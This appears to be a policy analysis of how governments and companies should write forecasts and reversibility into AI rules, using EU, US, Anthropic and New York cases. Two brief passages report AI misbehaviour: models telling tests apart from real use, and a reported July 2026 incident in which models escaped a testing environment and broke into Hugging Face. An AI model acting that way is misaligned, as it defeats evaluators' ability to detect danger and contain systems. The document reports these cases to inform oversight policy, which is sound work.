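A late rule can't undo what happened before it. The clearest case is a model whose weights a developer has published. Bengio and colleagues explain that websites can take down their copies, which stops many casual users, but people who have already downloaded the model can keep, modify and share it. The developer can't make them install a safer version. The EU's postponement has a similar but milder effect, since some high-risk systems sold before the new deadline can stay exempt for years.

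Habits also become harder to change as more people adopt a technology. According to the OECD, the share of firms using AI rose from 8.7% in 2023 to 20.2% in 2025. A rule introduced in 2025 would have had to change how more than twice as many firms worked as one introduced in 2023.

Early rules also have lasting effects. Some governments regulate AI models only if the computing power used to train them exceeds a threshold. Developers have since found ways to improve models by using more computing power when the models answer questions, so Bengio and colleagues warn that training thresholds may become less effective. A legislature can change the threshold, but that won't recover the money companies spent complying with the old one or bring back products that small companies abandoned because they couldn't afford to comply.

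Waiting is less useful when evidence arrives slowly. Developers keep much of their safety information private, and models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so tests could miss dangerous abilities. If a year of testing has only a 20% chance of settling the question, the official in the testing-centre example should build now even at 58%, because 20% is below the 28% threshold. Requiring developers to share test results could make waiting more valuable without committing the government to a stricter rule.

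The right answer can also differ between risks. Bengio and colleagues describe strong evidence for some harms, such as those from AI-generated media, while the case for others still rests on laboratory studies and theory. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) proposes addressing some severe risks now and deferring others until there is more evidence about the capabilities behind them. It argues that precautions based on limited evidence are more likely to backfire, but that waiting for conclusive evidence isn't viable when the harm could be severe.

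Putting off action on a risk assumes that people will see the danger in time, which is itself a forecast. DeepMind's researchers expect that they will if safety research speeds up alongside AI. Recent forecasts have mostly underestimated the speed of AI progress, so a government that relies on this expectation should check it regularly.

A government that delays a decision doesn't always keep its options open. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), which models how companies adopt AI, repeats a warning from business strategy research that a delay counts as an option only if the decision-maker has a credible right to act later, faces a limited loss in the meantime, and will have a meaningful decision to make. Suppose a ministry says it is waiting for evidence but has no legal power to halt a release and no date for reviewing the question. By this standard it has chosen to do nothing, and it should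 compare that policy with the others in its table.

### Reducing the damage instead of predicting it

The Short Guide to Managing AI Risks for Policymakers, written by three researchers with support from the Quebec AI institute Mila, offers a way to act without settling the forecast first. It is the source of the OECD article's advice to reduce vulnerabilities, limit the spread of harm and keep the capacity to adapt.

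A power company could train staff to run the network by hand after a cyberattack. Suppose this costs 3 units and would halve a loss of 100. The training is worthwhile if the chance of an attack is above 6%. If it would also save 2 units during ordinary computer failures, the threshold falls to 2%. The company still needs a rough idea of the danger but doesn't need to know which AI model might cause it or when.

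A government could limit the spread of harm by stopping hospitals from all relying on the same AI model, since a fault in that model could affect every hospital. It could keep its capacity to adapt by employing people who can test new models, even before it has decided what to do with the results. Bengio and colleagues also consider resilience important, since other safeguards will probably fail to prevent some incidents. Their examples include stronger infrastructure and tools that detect AI-generated content.

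The guide's approach works best when society can recover from the damage. Hand-operated controls can shorten a blackout, but spare capacity would help little if people permanently lost control of advanced AI systems. A government facing that kind of danger has to prevent the harm or accept the risk, so it still needs some idea of how likely the harm is.

### Measures that are too weak or last too long

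Some critics think the danger calls for much stronger action. Scott (2026), in *We need all hands on deck to head off AI risks*, argues for a response on the scale of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. Scott also describes efforts to slow the release of new models, which would allow time for safer designs and for regulation to catch up.

This disagreement is partly about which choice to keep open. A light reporting rule is easy for a government to repeal, but it lets developers take steps that nobody can reverse. A strict limit on new models is a much bigger commitment for the government and companies, but it means society can still decide later how far the technology should go. An official who calls a policy "reversible" should therefore say whether they mean the rule or its effects.

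Stricter measures aren't always a better way to gain time. If only one country imposes a limit, developers elsewhere may go ahead, and that country then loses the benefits without keeping the choice open. The case for a strict limit therefore depends on another causal forecast, that the limit would work, and someone has to check that forecast too.

Temporary measures can also become permanent. Britain brought back income tax in 1842 as a three-year measure and still has it. In the licensing example, the temporary halting power causes a loss of 10 units over two years if the models prove harmless. If Congress kept renewing it for ten years, the loss would be 50, and the halting power would be better than doing nothing only if the chance of danger were above about 45%, rather than 14%. An official who expects repeated renewals should use the higher figure from the start.

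Rules that are too easy to change cause a different problem, because uncertainty about the law gives companies a reason to delay investing. Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, observes that companies can't recover most of what they invest but can often wait, and that the option to wait has value.

Suppose a company could spend $10 million to build a laboratory for testing AI models. The laboratory would earn $4 million a year for five years, as long as a testing rule stays in force. The government has a 50% chance of repealing the rule after one year.

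- If the company builds now, it gains $10 million if the rule survives and loses $6 million if it doesn't, for an average gain of $2 million.
- If it waits a year and builds only if the rule survives, it gains $6 million half the time, for an average of $3 million.

The company therefore waits, and the government has a testing rule but no laboratory. Building now becomes the better choice if the chance of repeal falls below 40%. The government could promise to keep the basic duty to test in place for five years while remaining free to change which tests it requires. That would give the company a reason to build and still let officials respond to new evidence.

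### How to judge whether a measure is reversible

A law with an expiry date may look reversible even when its effects are not. An official can check by asking how to end the law, who would resist, and which effects would remain.

For a law, the official should find out what happens if nobody acts. The temporary halting power expires automatically, whereas a permanent licensing law continues until Congress repeals it. The official should also consider how long repeal would take, since the EU only just managed to postpone its high-risk duties before they started. Permits and contracts made under a law may also outlast it.

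For institutions, the official should list who would lose if the measure ended. A licensing office has staff whose jobs depend on it, and companies that already hold licences may want to keep the system because it discourages new rivals. A measure can also be hard to restart. Congress could close a licensing office in a month, but hiring and training new staff to reopen it might take the 19 months estimated for the first office from the invented reference class.

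Officials should ask whether reversing a choice would put people back where they would have been without it. If a regulator halts a harmless model, the company can release it later and loses only time. If a regulator allows a dangerous model to run on its developer's servers, the developer can switch it off, but that won't repair the damage already done and may disrupt businesses that depend on it.

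| Decision | In law | In institutions | In practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halt dangerous releases for two years | Expires unless Congress renews it | Needs few staff, so few people would fight to keep it | Companies can release harmless models later |
| License every release | Continues until Congress repeals it | Staff and licensed companies may defend it | Small companies that closed may not return |
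| Let a developer offer a model on its own servers | A regulator can stop it if the law gives it that power | Business customers may resist | The developer can withdraw the model |
| Let a developer publish a model's weights | A later law can ban new releases | Companies that built products on the model may resist | Nobody can recall every copy |

The official can turn the answers into a number for the earlier calculation. Suppose an unnecessary licensing rule loses 15 units a year, plus 10 that repeal can't restore because some start-ups have closed. If repeal takes two years, the total loss is 40 units. If delaying a needed rule for a year would lose 20 units, the government should adopt the rule now only if it is more than about 67% sure the rule is needed. If the rule instead expires after six months, the loss from an unnecessary rule falls to 17.5 units and the threshold to about 47%.

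Those figures assume that the measure ends on time. Before recommending it, the official should ask the team to write the order that would end it, name the person who would sign that order, and estimate how long each step would take. The team should also explain how it would bring the measure back if the danger returned. If the team can't do this, the official should treat the measure as permanent when calculating the loss from a mistake.

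## Writing forecasts into AI rules

Forecasters can revise an estimate quickly, but once it is written into a rule, it stays there until someone with the authority changes it. Suppose the official's licensing bill covers models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power, because forecasters expect every dangerous model to exceed that amount. That threshold could still determine which models need a licence years after the forecasters have changed their minds.

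Four recent decisions relied on forecasts: a threshold in EU law, an American export rule, a company's promise to pause, and a state law. They differ in how firmly people relied on the forecast, which flexible options they had, and what it took to change the decision.

### The EU's computing threshold

The EU AI Act puts extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", those that could cause harm on a very large scale. Providers must evaluate these models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. Under Article 51 of the Act, regulators presume that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

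Lawmakers originally planned to regulate AI systems based on their use. The arrival of ChatGPT and similar models during the negotiations led them to add rules for the models themselves, according to CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank.

The threshold works only if few companies pass it and training computation remains a good indicator of a model's capability. In a statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the independent experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter in the EU's code of practice say they wrote the chapter for about 5 to 15 providers. They also warn that, by some estimates, hundreds of models will pass the threshold within a few years.

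*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission, forecast how many models would have passed 10²⁵ operations by dates between August 2025 and August 2026. Its forecasts ranged from 25 to 2,007.

Regulators would need very different numbers of staff at the two ends of that range. The Commission's evaluation unit had 36 people in July 2026 (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). If assessing a model took three people two months, the unit could assess 72 models a year. It would need about four months for 25 models and about 28 years for 2,007.

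Using training computation as the measure does not by itself show overconfidence. Erben and colleagues recommend it partly because companies can estimate it before training starts, outsiders can check it, and it points to the developers with the most money. Lawmakers also allowed for uncertainty. The European Commission's *Recital 111*, part of the Act's preamble, describes an "initial threshold" that regulators should adjust over time. A company can argue that its model should be exempt, and the Commission can add a model that falls below the threshold.

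### How newer training methods weaken the threshold

EU negotiators agreed on the AI Act in December 2023. The computing power used to train notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024. If that growth continued, a threshold that matched the largest models at the time of the agreement would have had to be 40 to 73 times higher to match them in August 2026. That month, the Commission gained the power to restrict access to models and to fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

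Erben and colleagues recommend raising the threshold to 10²⁶. By August 2026 it would still have needed to be four to seven times higher to match the largest models, because training runs growing at that rate become ten times larger every 17 to 20 months.

Developers have also found ways to improve models while adding little to the count. Suppose a company trains a basic model with 8 × 10²⁴ operations, then uses another 10²⁴ to teach it to reason through problems. The total is just below the threshold, but the model could outperform a 2023 model trained with three times as many operations. The count also leaves out the computing power a model uses to answer questions after its release.

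The count itself is uncertain. Analysts can estimate it from the hardware and the length of the training run, or from the size of the model and the amount of training data. The two estimates can differ by up to a factor of two, so the same model might be put at 7 × 10²⁴ by one method and 1.4 × 10²⁵ by the other, which are on opposite sides of the threshold.

It is unclear whether the threshold should go up or down, because that depends on the regulator's goal. Better algorithms let developers reach a given ability with less computation, so a regulator that wants to cover every model with that ability should lower the threshold. A regulator that wants to study only the few most advanced models should raise it as those models grow. Erben and colleagues ask the authorities to say which goal they have.

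### Why the number has not changed

The Commission can change the threshold without a new law by adopting a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the national governments object. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on local firms. Experts including Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. The Commission planned to brief governments that September.

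By April 2026 the EU still hadn't committed to changing the 10²⁵ threshold, according to *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026). The official text of 27 July 2026 keeps it, although the EU amended other parts of the AI Act that month.

The Commission had a rule it could easily change but left it alone, perhaps partly because companies need predictable rules. A training run takes two to six months, so a sudden change could affect a developer halfway through one. Nothing here suggests that a forecast made the flexible option look unnecessary, so this isn't a case of crowding out.

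A different threshold would not have closed every gap. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a restricted testing environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) summarises reporting that the case fell into a gray area because the Act generally exempts testing before release. That exemption makes sense only if serious harm rarely happens during testing, and the threshold does not show that forecast.

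### The American chip rule

In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the US Commerce Department issued a rule on exports of advanced AI chips. Close allies could buy chips with few limits, while countries under American arms embargoes, including China, remained largely barred. Most other countries faced a cap of roughly 50,000 advanced chips each through 2027, with exceptions for small orders and approved companies.

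The caps made sense only if the forecast was right that the number of chips in a country would determine whether anyone there could build powerful AI. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a country that put all 50,000 in one place could complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in about 58 days. If the largest runs kept growing four- to fivefold a year, the same chips would need between two and a half and four years to complete a frontier run two years later. The cap would therefore be loose at first and very tight by 2027, unless developers learned to get the same results with less computation. DeepSeek released its cheaply trained model days after the rule came out.

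The rule set exact numbers but was easy to withdraw. The Commerce Department allowed 120 days for comments, and most of the requirements did not start until 15 May 2025. On 13 May the department, now under the Trump administration, announced that it would withdraw the rule and not enforce it. It said the rule would burden American companies and damage relations with countries in the lower group. Older export controls stayed in force.

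Nobody can tell whether the forecast behind the caps was right, because the caps never took effect. The withdrawal was also based on a judgement about diplomacy and business rather than on new evidence about chips.

One part of the rule needed no forecast of how fast AI would advance. It exempted closed models from the weight controls if they were less powerful than the best model whose weights anyone could download, so the controls would have loosened automatically as open models improved.

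*Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025) compares how governments can change their AI rules. At least two American AI policies ended in 2025, including President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January along with its reporting requirements. The EU AI Act is much harder to amend as a whole, but it lets the Commission change some important provisions. The American policies were easier to reverse, but the new administration used that flexibility to end them rather than adjust them.

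### Anthropic's pledge and its threshold

AI companies set their own thresholds, usually based on what a model can do. In its 2023 safety policy, Anthropic promised to pause training more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind. That promise preserved the option of not training a dangerous model, so the company wouldn't have to contain one.

Anthropic's pledge to pause unilaterally rested on an unstated forecast that it could bear to stop alone, perhaps because rivals or governments would adopt similar limits. The company had already hedged against the possibility that they wouldn't, with a clause, noted by Mengesha, that let it lower its safeguards if another developer reached a dangerous capability without them. It ended the pledge in February 2026. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down* that in September Amodei, the chief executive,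 said the whole industry must slow down and asked for an exemption from competition law so that companies could coordinate on safety.

So the company gave up a cautious option, probably because of competition and not because a forecast had made AI look safer. A company that pauses alone falls behind its rivals, and the public gains little if those rivals continue.

The change also required no vote outside the company. A Future of Life Institute comparison (2025) lists policy versions from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, all dated between April and September 2025. Companies can update such policies faster than legislatures can amend laws, which also makes inconvenient promises easier to drop.

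In an amended filing for its stock market listing in November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had met its policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. The threshold is met if the company either observes the speed-up or expects it. Anthropic based its finding on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had seen current models do.

METR's November assessment shows why a rule based on the observed pace would be hard to apply. If the threshold were twice the earlier pace, METR's plausible range of about 1.3 to 3 times would fall on both sides of it. A company that waited for proof could spend months arguing about which estimate to use, but it could answer sooner if it asked whether the pace was likely to pass the threshold.

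An early warning matters only if it leads to action. Anthropic has ended its unilateral pledge, so it now has more freedom to decide what to do when it passes a threshold.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million and models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. They must publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours.

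The revenue test depends on a forecast that the companies most able to cause large-scale harm will also be rich. If revenue doubles every year, a company with $450 million would pass the threshold in about two months, while one with $50 million would take more than three years. If the smaller company trained an equally dangerous model, perhaps by building on one that anyone can download, it could stay outside the main duties for most of that time.

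The flexible alternative was to let a regulator add companies based on what their models can do, as the Commission can under the AI Act. That would close the gap but give officials more discretion and companies less certainty. Publishing a framework under the law still leaves the state free to adopt stricter rules later.

New York's legislature would have to pass an amendment to change the law's figures for revenue and computing power, which are the same as those in California's SB 53. Uniform rules are easier for companies to follow, but if the figures turn out to be wrong, both states will have the same gap and need separate votes to close it.

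| Decision | Forecast behind it | Flexible option | What change took |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU threshold | Training computation will identify a few leading models | Commission can amend the number | A delegated act, with none adopted by July 2026 |
| US chip rule | The number of chips will decide where powerful AI develops | Earlier controls and a comment period | One announcement, four months later |
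| Anthropic's pledge | Pausing alone would be bearable | The pause itself | A decision by the company |
| RAISE Act | The most dangerous developers will have high revenue | Letting a regulator add companies | A vote in the legislature |

None of these decisions clearly shows a forecast displacing a robust or reversible option. The EU kept its flexible power but didn't use it, the American rule was easy to undo, and Anthropic dropped its pledge while AI was advancing quickly. New York comes closest, because its fixed numbers left no room for a regulator's judgement, but lawmakers may have preferred them for certainty.

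### Observed and predicted triggers

Some triggers in AI rules depend on a past event, such as an incident that a company must report under the RAISE Act, while others depend on a prediction. The EU AI Act uses both. *Recital 112*, part of the Act's preamble reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, explains that a company must notify regulators within two weeks of passing the computing threshold or learning that it will.

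Rules that apply once a developer expects its model to pass a threshold give regulators more time but less information. Erben and colleagues estimate that, about one to three weeks before the main training run begins, developers know they will pass the threshold. Nobody can test the model at that point because it hasn't been trained yet.

Kolt and colleagues argue that waiting for observed evidence can be a worse mistake than acting early. If harm spreads through connected systems like an epidemic, each month of delay can multiply the damage, while the burden of acting early often grows steadily. They accept that precaution can sacrifice the benefits of a new technology, and suggest acting on incomplete evidence mainly when harm could spread quickly.

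According to Mengesha, false alarms damage a trigger's credibility and create pressure to relax it, while missed warnings let harm build up unnoticed. Companies also resist fixed triggers because these limit managers' freedom. Without steady funding, monitoring can decay into occasional checks that come too late to help.

Suppose the licensing official needs nine months to set up a rule. Each month of danger without the rule causes a loss of 10 units, and each month with the rule but no danger causes a loss of 2.

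With an observed trigger, the rule takes effect nine months after the danger arrives, for a loss of 90 units. With a predicted trigger, the official starts work nine months before the forecast date, so the rule takes effect on that date. Suppose that, when the danger is real, the forecast date is right half the time, with no loss. The danger arrives 12 months late 30% of the time, for a loss of 24 units, and four months early 20% of the time, for a loss of 40. The average loss is about 15 units.

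| Trigger | Average loss if the danger arrives | Loss if it never does |
|---|---|---|
| Observed | 90 | 0 |
| Predicted, and the rule runs for five years | 15 | 120 |
| Predicted, and the rule expires after two years | 15 | 48 |
| Prediction starts the hiring, observation starts the rule | 10 | 30 |

The predicted trigger with a five-year rule is better than the observed one if the chance that the danger never arrives is below about 38%. An expiry date after two years raises that limit to about 61%, because a false alarm then does less damage. (The table assumes that legislators would renew the rule if the danger had arrived.)

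In the last row, the government hires staff when forecasters expect the danger and keeps them ready for up to five years, at 0.5 units a month. The rule starts only when a test detects the danger. This does better than the other predicted triggers in both columns, but only if the test detects the danger immediately. If detection takes three months, the average loss in the first column rises from 10 to about 34. A government with slow or unreliable tests would have more reason to let a prediction start the rule.

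If a company's duties depend on its own forecast of its progress, it can delay them by predicting a later date. Anthropic did the opposite when it declared its threshold met early, but companies selling shares have legal reasons to disclose risks, so it may not do the same in a year when it isn't selling shares. A regulator making the forecast may overestimate the danger to avoid blame. An official could ask both the company and the regulator for a forecast and require them to explain any large difference.

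Some triggers based on forecasts place almost no burden on anyone until a company meets them. The Commission's AI Office set a computing threshold for companies that modify other companies' models, although it knew of no modification large enough to bring a company under the systemic-risk duties. The office called this threshold "forward-looking", according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. If no company ever meets it, the forecast will have been wrong, but almost nobody will be worse off.

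### Whether the decision came before the forecast

Officials may decide first and cite a forecast afterwards, rather than being led into a bad decision by the forecast. The sociologist Lee Clarke studied a similar practice in *Mission Improbable* (1999), a book about plans for oil spills, evacuations around nuclear plants and survival after a nuclear war. Clarke calls many of these plans "fantasy documents" because they rested on little relevant experience and served mainly to persuade the public that an organisation was in control.

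Clarke argues that planners often treat an unprecedented disaster as a larger version of a familiar one. Before the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska in 1989, for example, the oil industry had a plan for a spill of 200,000 barrels there, though nobody had ever cleaned up most of the oil from a spill of that size in open water.

If policymakers use AI forecasts to justify decisions they have already made, better calibration would do little to improve policy. A minister who had settled on licensing would cite whichever estimate supported it, so the forecast would not have made the minister too sure.

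The four decisions give this explanation some support. In the EU, the threshold stayed the same even though expectations about the number of models changed a great deal. The chip rule ended with a change of government, before anyone could check a forecast about 2027. New York's legislature first passed a version that identified large developers by their spending on computing power, but the final version, negotiated with the governor, adopted California's revenue figure, which looks more like a result of bargaining than of forecasting.

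But the evidence is indirect. The Commission may have kept its threshold because it was short of staff or worried about predictability, and public documents rarely record what officials believed before they decided. Clarke also studied plans that looked implausible, so his cases can't show how common fantasy documents are. Regulators can measure whether a model passes the EU threshold, which is an important difference from those plans.

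A forecast cited after a decision has been made can still discourage critics, and other governments may copy the number without knowing how little support it had. Paz (2025) argues in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* that complying with rules can also mislead, because audits and paperwork can create a false sense of control while the harm moves elsewhere. The argument is plausible, but the paper offers no data.

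An official can test whether a forecast affects a decision by asking colleagues, before they see it, which result would change their choice. In the licensing example, someone who prefers doing nothing should switch to the halting power if the chance of danger is above about 14%. If nobody can name such a figure, the forecast is not affecting the decision, and money spent on improving it may be wasted.

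### Review dates and amendment powers

Erben and colleagues suggest reviewing the computing threshold twice a year. At recent growth rates, the largest training runs would roughly double between reviews. The experts who wrote the safety chapter of the EU's code proposed reviewing the code about every two years, to give companies more certainty. If regulators reviewed the threshold that rarely, the largest runs could grow 16- to 25-fold between reviews.

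A regulator can avoid frequent reviews by tying the threshold to the largest known training run, for example at a tenth of its size. The threshold then changes without a forecast, but companies can influence it. If one developer announced a run of 5 × 10²⁷ operations, the threshold would jump to 5 × 10²⁶ and exempt every model below that. Erben and colleagues therefore lean towards a permanent expert body that monitors developments, with published projections so that companies can plan.

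An amendment power works only if someone has to use it. Kolt and colleagues point out that AI rules rarely specify what information should lead to a change, and think this can be an advantage because nobody can list every contingency in advance. Article 51 of the EU AI Act obliges the Commission to amend the threshold "when necessary", but sets no deadline for deciding. As a compromise, lawmakers could leave open the reasons for a change but require the regulator to raise the threshold, lower it or publish a defence of it every six months.

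There is little evidence yet on whether reviews of AI rules lead to changes, because most of the rules are less than three years old. Under California's SB 53, a state department must recommend every year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to update the law's definitions. Any change would need the legislature's approval.

### Expiry clauses and recorded assumptions

Legislators sometimes let laws with expiry clauses lapse. The US ban on certain semi-automatic weapons, passed in 1994, ended on schedule in 2004. But Congress repeatedly extended a surveillance power in the 2001 Patriot Act that was due to expire in 2005, and it lapsed only in 2020. These examples show that an expiry date forces a decision but doesn't guarantee that legislators will base it on evidence. Two examples can't show how often legislatures use expiry dates well.

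Lawmakers can also record the assumptions behind a rule, so that a later reviewer knows what to check. The EU's code already requires something similar of companies that sign it. Each must estimate when one of its models will exceed the highest risk tier its models have reached so far, and explain its assumptions and uncertainties. The estimate can be a range or a set of probabilities. When a company updates its safety framework, it must record what changed and why.

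Digital Watch's *EU advances GPAI framework with focus on forecasting systemic risks* reports that the Commission is considering combining estimates from across the industry of when AI models will gain dangerous capabilities. Combining them could show that one company expects a dangerous capability two years later than its rivals do. It could also spread a shared mistake, as a single set of government scenarios can, so the Commission should keep the individual estimates and their assumptions.

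For the licensing bill, the official could put the assumptions next to the power that depends on them:

"Congress adopts this halting power because it estimates at least a 14% chance of large-scale harm within two years, and expects the power to cut the loss by 60%. The department will check both assumptions every June and December. If either no longer holds, it must, within 60 days, change the trigger or publish its reasons for keeping it. The power ends after four years unless Congress renews it."
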